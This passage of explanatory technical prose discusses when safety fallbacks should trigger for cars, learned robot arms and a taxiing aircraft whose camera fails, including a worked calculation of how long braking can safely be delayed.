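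At high speed, even perfect knowledge of the road does not help, because the car has to brake while the driver could still steer around the obstacle. If the driver plans to change lanes at the last moment, the nuisance budget is negative, so no trigger time can both prevent the crash and avoid interrupting the driver.

A more basic difficulty for robot arms with learned policies is that nobody can calculate their last safe moment in advance. *RESCUE* could look for it only by replaying runs many times in a simulator, and a real arm cannot replay a run. The arm's recovery may also rely on the same policy as the original movement, so the unfamiliar situation that made the movement go wrong could also invalidate a prediction that the recovery will succeed.

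The ranking of requirements is also poorly suited to a machine without a human operator. When Auto GCAS stays inactive because its data is doubtful, a trained pilot is usually still flying the aircraft, whereas a driverless machine whose fallback stays inactive is still being run by the controller that may be failing.

A simple, separate fallback can still allow some delay. Suppose the taxiing aircraft whose camera fails in the rain is moving at 5 metres per second, 1.3 metres from the centre line and pointing 7 degrees off course. If it holds its heading, it will drift sideways by about 0.6 metres each second. Braking at 2 m/s² adds less than a metre of drift, so the aircraft could wait about six seconds before braking and still stop before the runway's edge, 6 metres from the centre line.

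That would be long enough to ignore two seconds of glare, but it would be safe only if the last position before the failure was accurate and the aircraft could hold its heading without the camera. If the monitor detected the failure late, the aircraft might already have used part of the six seconds.
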